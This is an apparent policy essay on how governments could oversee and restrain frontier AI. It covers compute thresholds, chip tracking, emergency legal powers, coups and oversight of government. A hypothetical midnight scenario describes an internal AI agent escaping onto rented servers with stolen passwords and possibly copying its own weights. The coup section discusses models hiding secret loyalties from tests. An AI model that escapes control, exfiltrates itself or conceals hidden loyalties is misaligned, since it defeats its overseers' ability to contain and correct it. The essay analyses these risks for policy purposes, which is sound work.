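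Fines are slow because the company must have at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings and can then go to the EU's Court of Justice. The July rules therefore let the Commission act faster by ordering interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act. A dangerous model whose developer has complied with the Act would not meet this test, although the Commission could still request its withdrawal under Article 93. A developer might also challenge the power itself, because it appears only in the July rules and the Act required the Commission only to write procedures.

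So far, the Commission has mostly asked questions. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that its AI Office sent formal requests in late August about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. On 6 November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents their agents had caused and which had happened in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters the companies had sent incident reports, but her officials lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

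It is also disputed whether the AI Act covers those incidents, since it excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A Commission official said the rules do not apply during tests, but do if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers disagree. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the Act applies from the moment a developer deploys a system internally. Even on that reading, the Commission could not stop a training run.

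Staffing also limits the EU AI Office. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate. Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### Limiting training through compute

A government that wanted to limit training would probably do so through compute, because a frontier model needs a very large number of chips. These are usually in one place because, after each batch of data, they have to combine their changes to the weights before they can continue. Suppose these changes fill one terabyte and training takes 100,000 batches. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, each exchange would take about 2.2 hours, and all the exchanges about 25 years. Data centres avoid this delay with short links that are thousands of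 times as fast.

Distributed training, which splits the work between distant sites, weakens this constraint. If each site could work through 500 batches between exchanges, training would need only 200 exchanges, which would take less than three weeks over the same slow connection. Companies and smaller groups are publishing research on such methods.

A compute threshold is a legal rule that applies once a training run exceeds a set number of calculations. In the EU, the developer must then notify regulators and meet extra duties, but a stricter law could ban the run. A company can estimate its compute before training starts, when nobody can yet measure the model's abilities. However, compute is only a rough guide to danger, because a small model trained on virus data may be dangerous while a much larger model may be harmless.

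Export controls limit foreign developers' access to advanced chips. The United States requires licences to export these chips to China, and its Entity List names foreign firms that need a licence for most American technology. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the list on 23 November. A week earlier, it had issued an interim rule addressing another gap, which let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres without importing any. These controls do not slow American developers, who can buy the chips at home.

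Chip tracking would help enforce such rules after a sale. In one method, a trusted server sends a coded message that only a particular chip can answer and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so the round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, takes at least 38 milliseconds. A chip in Singapore can answer in one or two. The test limits how far away the chip can be, but it does not show who is renting the chip or what they are doing with it.

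Better algorithms weaken all these controls. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose that training a certain model today takes 100,000 chips for 29 days, which is about 10^26 calculations. With the same kind of chip and the same training time, the number needed would fall as follows:

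| Yearly improvement | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 33,000 | 11,000 | 3,700 |
| 10 times | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 60 times | 1,700 | 28 | 1 |

At the slowest estimated rate, a government could keep control by occasionally lowering the threshold. At the fastest, after two years it would have to look for 28 chips, few enough to fit in one cabinet. The highest estimates may include gains from methods that work only at large scale or need an existing powerful model as a teacher, which would be less useful to someone hiding a small cluster. A threshold also doesn't account for the gains from giving a model more computing time after training, which AISI found to be large on cyber tasks.

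### The Closing Window

In his paper, Barnett examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development before they decide whether to use it. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. He assumes a demanding form of restraint, in which states would ban training runs above a compute threshold, move all large groups of chips into monitored data centres and track every new chip. They would also restrict research that makes the threshold less effective, and inspect one another. People could keep using existing models.

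Barnett describes 15 pathways to losing this option, in four groups, and grades how reversible each one is:

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Untracked existing chips; untracked new production | Methods of deceiving chip monitors |
| Thresholds | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI and longer running times | Distributed training; failed limits on research | |
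| Dangerous models | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that can sustain itself | | |
| Politics | | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical changes | Company influence; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

Barnett rates developing a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, even if the company never releases it. Training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but the finished model can run on a few. Training also leaves copies of the weights on many machines, and a state cannot prove to a rival that it has deleted them all. Governments would then have to monitor small groups of chips as well as large ones. A government that intends to act therefore has good reason to do so before training.

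The argument depends heavily on which models count as dangerous. Barnett's definition includes any model that someone could modify to give substantial help in building a harmful successor. Agents already carry out much of Anthropic's research, so a strict reader could say that such models exist today and that his preferred plan has therefore already failed. He assumes that they don't yet exist, but gives no test for this. He acknowledges that nobody knows where the points of no return are. He also graded reversibility by his own judgement rather than by measurement.

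His recommendations are more modest than the full plan:

- Governments should find out where AI chips are and require new ones to have location checks that owners cannot switch off. They should also encourage small buyers to rent chips from large data centres.
- They should use export controls on manufacturing equipment to keep chip production in few places.
- They should pay for, or require, monitoring technology that can tell training from ordinary use.
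- Developers should have to report capabilities, incidents and their stocks of chips, and the law should protect whistleblowers.
- The United States and China should exchange information on data centres and on what their most advanced models can do.

### Objections to controlling compute

Barnett calls the cost of these steps relatively small. That is plausible for a register of large data centres, but less so for discouraging sales to small buyers, because universities and start-ups would depend even more on a few cloud companies, some of which build frontier models themselves. Limits on research would do much more harm, because the efficiency gains that undermine a threshold also make AI cheaper for hospitals and schools. The limits would also delay or prevent some valuable discoveries.

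Surveillance would grow as the threshold fell. Barnett suggests regular interviews with researchers and says internet providers could look for data traffic that resembles distributed training. If 28 chips were enough for a dangerous model, inspectors would have a reason to visit ordinary university departments. A government can register large data centres without this surveillance, and it should set a minimum size in law so that officials cannot gradually extend the register to everyone.

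Enforcement would also be incomplete. Suppose the world had 20 million advanced chips and governments tracked 99% of them. The remaining 200,000 would be enough for two training runs of 100,000 chips each if somebody could bring them together, but they would be much less useful scattered among hundreds of smugglers. States may also refuse to let rivals into military data centres. Barnett replies that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust. But software is far easier to copy and hide than missiles.

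These objections are much stronger against the full plan than against the early steps. Chip registers and location checks already help catch smugglers, even if no government ever limits training. A ban on publishing better algorithms has drawbacks from the first day and makes sense only for governments that have already decided to restrict AI development.

Governments can also make it easier for companies to slow down voluntarily. In June 2026 a Republican congressman proposed an exemption from competition law for companies that coordinate delays to reduce AI security risks (Latta, in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*). The exemption would cover only agreements made exclusively for that purpose, and companies would not have to use it.

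### American emergency powers

After the Hugging Face attack, House members presented a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. Without such a law, a president who wanted to stop a training run would have to rely on older statutes:

| Law | What it allows | Doubt about training |
|---|---|---|
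| Export Control Reform Act (2018) | Licences for sending technology abroad or sharing it with foreign nationals in the United States | American staff who train a model on American machines export nothing |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | Blocking transactions that involve foreign interests, once the president declares an emergency over a threat from abroad | The company, the chips and the danger may all be American |
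| Defense Production Act (1950) | Giving defence orders priority and allocating materials, services and facilities | Congress wrote it to secure production, not to prohibit it |
| Communications Act (1934), section 706 | Closing or taking over communication facilities in a war or under threat of war | A data centre that is training a model is hardly a communication facility |

Some of these laws could stop a training run indirectly. An export order that bars foreign nationals from a model, like the June order, also bars the developer's foreign employees, and few developers could finish a run without them. The president might also use the Defense Production Act to reserve a company's chips for military work. A court could see either step as a pretext for stopping the run.

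The Supreme Court has often insisted that such powers come from Congress. In 1952 it ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. In February 2026 it held that the 1977 emergency law does not authorise tariffs. An order of doubtful legality may still work for a few days, since Anthropic cut off its customers within hours in June. Its legality matters more if a company refuses to comply or the government needs the restriction to last for months.

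### A call at 11 p.m.

Suppose a Californian developer calls the White House at 2 a.m. Washington time one night in December 2026. For the past three hours, one of the company's internal agents has been working on rented servers in Virginia and Germany, using stolen passwords. The company cannot rule out that the agent has copied its own weights.

**11 p.m. to midnight.** The developer can act fastest because it can stop the agent's runs, cancel its passwords and block outgoing traffic without waiting for an order. It should first save the logs and the machines' memory if this takes only minutes, because switching the machines off destroys some of the evidence. Officials need to know at once whether the weights have left the company. Barnett puts the weights of the leading open models at about one terabyte. At one gigabit per second, a copy of that size started at 8 p.m. would have finished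 by about 10:15.

The law requires very little in this first hour. California may not require a report if nobody is hurt, and even when there is an imminent danger to life, the developer has 24 hours to report it. The Super Intelligence Force's demand for notification probably isn't legally binding. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which most leading developers have signed, allows five days for an initial report on a serious security breach, including one in which a model copies its own weights. The companies that own the rented servers need to know long before any of these deadlines.

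Between midnight and 2 a.m., the cloud company in Virginia can suspend the account under its own terms of service. If it hesitates, the FBI can ask a federal judge for a warrant by telephone. The FBI has gone further before, obtaining court approval in 2021 to remove hackers' software from hundreds of privately owned computers. CISA can order federal civilian agencies to disconnect affected systems, but it can only advise a private company. The NSA can help trace the agent but has no general power to give orders to American companies.

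**2 a.m. to 6 a.m.** It is late morning in Germany. The cloud company there can also close the account voluntarily, but an American warrant does not bind it in the same way. Under an international convention on cybercrime, police forces keep contact points available around the clock. The FBI can use them to ask its German counterparts to have the data preserved, though a formal request for the data takes longer.

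**6 a.m. to 11 a.m.** Officials and the developer warn every organisation the agent may have entered and publish technical signs of the intrusion so others can check their systems. They also have to decide whether the public version of the model shares the fault. Commerce could send another export letter, which would stop customers. The European Commission could consider interim measures if the model were on sale in the EU and there was evidence of a breach. Neither step would stop an agent that already has a copy of itself.

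By the next evening, the companies can change the passwords, close the accounts and restore damaged files from backups. But they cannot make someone forget private data, and they cannot prove that no copy of the weights survives. If a copy does survive, investigators have to search for a few chips among millions. Barnett cites a RAND report on extreme countermeasures, such as shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. These would do enormous damage and might still miss a copy in a shielded data centre.

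The most useful legal change for such an emergency would be to let a designated official order a cloud company to isolate particular machines for 72 hours and save their contents, with a hearing before a judge within a day. If the alarm were false, the owner could have the machines back that week, and the state could pay for the interruption. A general power to switch off data centres would reach further, but it could also cut off hospitals and emergency services that had nothing to do with the AI agent.

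### Britain's plans

On 12 October 2026 Narayan announced that Britain's digital ministry, its National Cyber Security Centre and AISI would work out how to respond to and contain incidents involving AI agents. The government would also amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover reporting of serious incidents and near misses, AI risks to essential services, and proper reviews of serious cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine. If Parliament agrees, British law would cover near misses, which California's law does not.

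The announcement did not include a power to shut down a model. Richard Wainwright of the security company Okta asked the government to consider kill switches in the bill, while Carla Baker of Palo Alto Networks warned against heavy-handed rules. Neal Swaelens of Manifold Security said that the effect of compulsory reporting would depend on which organisations it covered and how the law defined an incident. He also said that companies had to monitor their agents while they ran, a point the Medicare breach supports.

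Britain already has some wider powers. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations that last up to 30 days, but Parliament must approve them within seven days. The cyber bill, as introduced in 2025, would also let ministers direct regulated organisations to act against threats to national security. If the agent in the example had rented servers in London, these powers might have let ministers isolate those servers. Ministers would still have needed the developer in California to tell them which servers to look for.

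## Oversight of the government's own conduct

A minister who can isolate servers in an emergency could use that power against a company that has criticised the government. Officials can favour one developer over its rivals, and testers can hold back a finding that embarrasses ministers. The state is also a large user of AI. Felt and Pan (2026), in *Governance of AI*, count 3,611 uses that American federal agencies had reported by April 2026, including 445 "high-impact" ones. They find that agencies apply the rules unevenly and that no statute defines which uses are permissible.

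Chip exports show how suspicions of favouritism arise. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce Department agents were investigating Megaspeed for suspected smuggling of Nvidia chips until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case went to the Justice Department. The department says it followed proper procedure. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings linked to the commerce secretary's family influenced his decisions. In November Trump and his vice president pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive. None of this proves corruption, but outsiders can't rule it out without the records.

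### The argument about AI-enabled coups

The most extreme danger is that a few people could use AI to take over the state. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research group Forethought, considers heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI companies the likeliest plotters. Its argument has three stated premises and needs a fourth:

1. Seizing and keeping power has always taken many willing people. Even dictators need soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse.
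2. AI will be able to replace them. The report is about future systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks.
3. A few people could control these systems. Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal only to themselves, someone could build in a secret loyalty, or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself.
4. Existing checks would fail, because courts and parliaments also rely on people to carry out their decisions.

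There is good historical evidence that a coup can fail when the people it relies on don't cooperate. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, soldiers and police were slow to act against parliament, and legislators voted the decree down within hours. Suppose a coup needs 100 people in key posts and each has a 5% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. If AI that always complies does the work of 90 of them, that chance rises to about 60%. Real plotters choose loyal people and can survive a few refusals, so the example exaggerates the protection that possible refusals provide, but automation still removes some of it.

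The second premise is a forecast. Armies still need people to guard, repair and supply their equipment, and replacing them would take years and be hard to hide. The third is partly plausible. A model that recognises tests could conceal a secret loyalty, but OpenAI couldn't keep its agents offline in July, so making thousands of agents reliably obey one person may be difficult. Exclusive access is also hard to keep while several developers have similar models, though an intelligence explosion could give one group a long lead.

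*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) describes three routes to power. Plotters could turn existing armed forces against the state, a private group could build its own AI-controlled force, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle checks and balances. The third seems the most likely, because it needs no robot soldiers and each step might be legal.

Plotters would also have to trust the AI with a great deal of power. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that a coup attempt would make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power, since the plotters couldn't easily use people to control the AI. This risk is a good reason for a would-be dictator to hesitate, but it also makes an attempt more dangerous for everyone else.

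Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, to have models checked for secret loyalties, and to share their best capabilities with several independent bodies. They want governments to write these duties into contracts and laws, buy military AI from several suppliers, and make sure no one person commands enough of it to stage a coup. Most of these measures are worthwhile even if a coup is very unlikely. Checks for secret loyalties, for example, might also reveal sabotage by foreign spies. But someone has to decide in advance which orders a model should refuse as unlawful, and a developer's leaders are among the possible plotters.

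### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In 2026 Anthropic and the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, went to court over who may set limits on military AI. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The contract terms for defence users always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). While these limits were in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

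That autumn the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The first threat implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security, even though the second implied that it was essential.

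Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain label and forbade military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. The formal decision of 3 March rested on a four-page memo that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had written the day before. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

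Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on defence procurement | Section 4713, on federal procurement |
| Ruling | 27 August, mainly for Anthropic | 25 September, for the Pentagon by 2 to 1 |
| Main reason | The government punished Anthropic for its public criticism | The Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would restrict Claude's design |
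| Effect | Blocks the government-wide ban and the wider boycott | Lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its systems and its contractors' work for it |

The wording of the laws explains part of the difference. Section 3252 covers the risk that an adversary may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system, and Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic didn't fit this description. Section 4713 includes the words "otherwise manipulate", which the appeals court read as covering any supplier that controls how its product works. That reading makes the law depend on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", in the majority's words, quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law did not cover a contractor that enforces its restrictions honestly and openly.

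The rulings are harder to reconcile on free speech. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, but it rejected Anthropic's retaliation claim, which concerned much the same events.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the request, since it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, civilian agencies may use Claude, and defence contractors may use it for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

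### Who may set the limits

The government makes the essentially democratic argument that voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, and that nobody elected Amodei. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, said in a post quoted by MeriTalk that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, adds that a military can't plan properly if an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had suggested that the Pentagon call them in real time if it needed an exception, which would be alarming during a missile attack.

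Lin's findings weaken this argument. Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's requests, and it can't alter or switch off a model it has delivered, so the limits were contractual promises. The government later argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. That concern is reasonable, since tests can miss hidden behaviour. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models that nobody fully understands, which supports testing every supplier's models rather than blacklisting one company.

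Anthropic argued that it knew its models' faults, that Claude was too unreliable to kill without human control, and that existing law was not written for surveillance by AI. The last point matters because American agencies can buy people's location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI could use it to follow millions of people rather than the few an analyst could follow. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the Pentagon answered that mass surveillance is illegal and that it doesn't want weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the two sides disagreed more about who would define these uses than about the uses themselves.

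Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that a government that distrusts a supplier can simply stop buying from it, as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports. The government's lawyer replied that the Pentagon had to act quickly. Anthropic's argument is stronger, because ending a contract would have removed Claude from military systems without telling thousands of other companies to avoid Anthropic. Punishing a supplier for its public statements also discourages others from warning that their products are unsafe. Michael now designs the government's incident-reporting system, and companies may remember this dispute when deciding what to tell him.

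A limit in one company's contract gives the public little protection, because the Pentagon can switch suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. Legislators should therefore decide which kinds of surveillance and autonomous weapons are acceptable, since a law would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it chose. Companies could still refuse to sell, in which case the government could buy elsewhere.

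### What legislatures can check

Democrats take control of Congress in January. They will need Trump's signature or many Republican votes to pass laws, but they can investigate without either. Lau and colleagues report that the Democrats' plans include hearings on chip exports, federal agencies' AI surveillance tools and companies' disclosure of safety incidents. Committees can demand documents and question officials under oath, but an administration can resist for months, and members may not know which documents to request.

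Democrats haven't settled who will do this oversight. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker, has not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their own responsibilities. A single panel could hire a few specialists and follow AI from chips to surveillance. Existing committees have staff, budgets and legal powers, and a new panel without those powers would achieve little.

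On 19 November, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. It plans to bring together developers, independent experts and officials to brief lawmakers after an AI incident, according to *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026). This could help members of both parties understand an incident before they vote on a response. But a caucus is an informal group that can't compel anyone to testify, so lawmakers will hear only what the briefers are willing to say.

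Congress used to have more in-house technical help. In 1972 it created the Office of Technology Assessment, which produced about 750 studies under a board split equally between Democrats and Republicans. In 1984 the office published a paper in which the physicist Ashton Carter, who had studied classified material, doubted that space weapons could provide a near-perfect defence against nuclear missiles. The Pentagon demanded that the office withdraw it, but outside experts the office consulted supported the paper. Congress stopped funding the office in 1995, partly to save money and partly because critics found it slow and biased.

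A similar office could help Congress judge CAISSI's findings or the Pentagon's claims about a model. The earlier office's method would be too slow, since its large studies often took more than a year. The new office would do better to keep a small permanent team with security clearances that could answer a committee's questions within weeks and publish longer studies later.

In September 2026, the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and members of the House of Lords, called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator. Human rights law is useful for overseeing government because it binds ministries and police forces as well as protecting people from companies. The committee can question ministers in public, but ministers can reject its advice. A single regulator would improve oversight of the state only if it could also inspect government departments.

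### Courts, auditors and inspectors

| Body | What it can check | Expertise | Access to secrets | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Policy, spending and officials' testimony | Few technical staff | Some members, fewer staff | Months |
| Courts | Whether a decision was lawful and its reasons genuine | Mostly from the parties' experts | Possible, but sometimes without the other side present | Weeks to suspend an order, months or years to decide |
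| Auditors | Whether a programme followed its rules and worked | Some technical teams | Limited for intelligence agencies | Often a year, usually after the event |
| Inspectors general | Waste and misconduct inside one agency | Few AI specialists | Usually good | Can start at once |

Judge Lin compared dates and found that officials had written their reasons after announcing their decision. Making that comparison didn't require her to understand an AI model. She also cited news reports that the NSA, part of the Defense Department, had begun using Anthropic's Mythos in April, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage.

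Courts are a weaker check on technical and military judgements. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the Pentagon's decision, partly because the country was in an active military conflict. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. But the difficulty of understanding AI is a poor reason by itself to defer to the defence secretary, because he can't see how it works either.

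Lawsuits also take time and need someone with a right to sue. The California court suspended the measures against Anthropic within weeks but took 171 days to reach its final ruling. The June controls on Fable 5 lasted only 18 days. People under secret surveillance may never learn that they have grounds to sue. In 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to foreign surveillance because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the surveillance was certain to affect them.

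Auditors can look for problems that nobody has complained about. If ten of the 445 high-impact federal uses of AI broke the rules, an auditor who examined 50 at random would have about a 70% chance of including at least one of the ten. But auditors can sample only the uses that agencies report, and the reporting rules exempt intelligence agencies. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, has long had difficulty obtaining those agencies' records.

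Inspectors general work inside agencies and can read secret files, so they are well placed to check whether analysts used AI to search for a minister's critics. But the US defence secretary can stop some of the Pentagon inspector general's investigations on national security grounds, though Congress must be told. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the legally required notice. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them. Fixed terms and removal only for a stated cause would make inspectors general more independent, but American courts may not allow Congress to limit the president's power this way.

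### Secrecy and accountability

Some secrecy about AI is necessary, because details of a dangerous skill or an unrepaired flaw can help attackers. Leaks also become more likely as more people read a report. If each reader has a 0.5% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with 20 readers and 63% with 200. But secrecy can also hide a careless test, illegal surveillance or a favour to a company. Smaller developers fear that the unpublished June framework hides such a favour.

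Committees with security clearance let a few legislators read classified material. Their main weakness is that members who discover abuse can't tell voters. Senator Ron Wyden knew for years that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, but he could only hint at it until Edward Snowden leaked the details in 2013. A committee needs cleared technical staff and a way to seek publication of its findings over an agency's objections.

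Delayed publication works better when the date is fixed in advance. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee finished a report on Russian interference in March 2019, but the public did not see it until July 2020, after a general election. The prime minister has to approve such reports before publication. A law could require an agency to publish its AI test results after six months unless a judge or a security-cleared committee agreed to a delay. The agency could still remove instructions that would help an attacker.

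Until then, a public summary can state which model the agency tested and when, which dangers it looked for, how confident it was, and what officials did about the result, while leaving out the test questions and any unfixed flaws. Similarly, American law has since 2015 required the government to review significant opinions of the secret court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance for release, and to publish at least a summary of any that must stay secret.

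A summary can be misleading if the agency writes it alone, so a security-cleared committee should compare it with the full report. The agency could also publish a digital fingerprint of the full report on the day it is finished, so anyone could later check an unedited copy for changes. If parts of the report had to stay secret, the committee could do this check instead.

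## Overall strategies for countries with and without frontier developers

A government with good testers, clear legal powers and proper oversight still has to decide what to use them for. A country with frontier developers can influence how fast the most advanced systems develop and who controls them. According to Chatham House, only the United States and China are trying to lead at the frontier. Every other country has to bargain over decisions made elsewhere or prepare for their consequences.

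A country with frontier developers can try to stay ahead of its rivals, hold back dangerous work, or take the work into public ownership. Each strategy depends on claims that its supporters often leave unstated.

### Staying ahead

1. Other countries will build much more capable AI whatever the host country does.
2. The leader will gain large military, economic and cyber advantages.
3. A rival's lead would be worse than the extra danger that comes with hurrying.
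4. The host country can keep its lead by moving fast and denying its rivals advanced chips.

American policy is closest to this argument. In November 2026 Trump called the technology "almost completely good" and rejected "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called the American lead the best defence against Chinese models that hackers already use.

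Rivals learn from the leader's published research and train their models on its outputs, so the claim that others will build advanced AI anyway is only partly true. Chatham House finds that China has probably been working towards human-level AI since 2017, but that its priority seems to be spreading less advanced AI through everyday life. If American developers slowed down, China might therefore not take their place quickly. Supporters of faster development can reply that a country can pursue both goals. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

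Hurrying to develop advanced AI is better than letting a rival country lead only if the hurrying country's own systems stay under control. An AI agent that escapes from a Californian company is no safer for Americans than one that escapes in Beijing. The best argument for seeking a lead despite this risk is that it gives a country time to work on safety, since a country six months ahead can spend three months on safety and still be in front. But competition discourages developers from using the time that way, so someone has to make them. The argument therefore supports regulating developers as well as seeking a lead.

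Chip controls may also weaken with use. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump said he wanted to sell China only "older chips", but that China would make its own if America sold it none. Bessent said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it is allowed to buy and was probably many years behind in making its own. If he is right, the controls protect the American lead for now. But threatening to withhold American chips will achieve nothing once China has learned to manage without them.

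### Restraint

1. At the current pace, AI has a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe.
2. Delay lowers that chance.
3. Rivals will also hold back, because each side can check the other or because both fear the same danger.
4. People lose less by waiting than they would lose in the catastrophe.

VOA reports that Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence. One milder restraint is a waiting period before a company uses a new model to build the next one.

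Delay does not automatically make anyone safer. If chips accumulate during a pause, the first developer to resume could advance very fast, leaving less time to react than under steady progress. Research on today's models may also fail to fix the faults of later ones. The case for delay is stronger when a government has a list of work to finish in that time, such as repairing hospital networks or building a testing centre, because that work stays useful whatever the next models are like.

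Verification is the hardest part, since the methods for checking large training runs are immature and better algorithms may make them ineffective. Persuasion might help, because the Chinese Communist Party has its own reasons to fear a system it can't control. According to the state news agency Xinhua, Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). China's rules for generative AI also call for equal emphasis on development and security. But such statements are easy to make, and China's government has a record of putting economic growth and military strength first. Letting foreign inspectors into a data centre would be much better evidence of its intentions.

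A government can find out whether its rival would slow AI development without first slowing its own. It can offer to delay training runs above a certain size if the rival does the same and allows checks. If the rival refuses, the government has lost almost nothing by making the offer.

### A single national project

1. Competing companies take fewer precautions than they would if they had no rivals.
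2. A single project would have no domestic rival, so it could set its own pace.
3. The state would be more careful than a company.
4. The state would also protect the model weights better from foreign spies.
5. Voters, courts and legislators could still control the people in charge.

A government could nationalise the leading developers, merge their most advanced work under a contract or build a new laboratory. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

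Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought tentatively argue against the idea in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They accept that one project would end the race between Western companies. But the race with China would continue, and it could intensify if Beijing saw the project as a bid for dominance. A state could also require strict security from several companies without merging them.

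History gives little support to the claim that a single project would improve security. Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project passed on enough information for the Soviet Union to test a close copy of an American bomb in 1949. In 2015 the US government revealed that hackers had stolen the personal records of about 21.5 million people from its personnel office. Intelligence agencies guard some secrets well, but a single project would give foreign spies one target to focus on.

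States also take risks when they feel threatened. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Marshall Islands was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had predicted, and the fallout reached inhabited islands. A public project has no shareholders, but it can face just as much pressure from generals to move quickly.

Hadshar and Davidson's most serious objection to a single project is that it concentrates power. When several companies have similar models, officials can check one company's claims against another's, and an engineer who refuses an improper order can work elsewhere. A single project removes both protections and gives its leaders exclusive access to the best systems, which is one of the conditions for an AI-enabled coup. Supporters could add independent overseers or foreign partners, though each partner with a veto would slow the project and reduce its advantage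 in a race.

### How beliefs change the choice

An example with invented figures shows why people with the same values can prefer different strategies. A catastrophe counts as a loss of 100. If the host country races, the chance of catastrophe is either 2% or 20%. If it holds back and its rival also holds back, that chance falls by four-fifths. If the rival doesn't, the chance stays the same and the rival's lead adds a loss of 10. If the host country sets up a national project, it stays in the race and cuts the chance of catastrophe by a quarter, but adds a 2% chance that someone uses the project to seize power, which also counts as a loss of 100.

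| Chance of catastrophe in a race | Chance that the rival joins in restraint | Expected loss: staying ahead | Expected loss: restraint | Expected loss: national project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20% | **2** | 9.7 | 3.5 |
| 2% | 80% | **2** | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| 20% | 20% | 20 | 24.8 | **17** |
| 20% | 80% | 20 | **9.2** | 17 |

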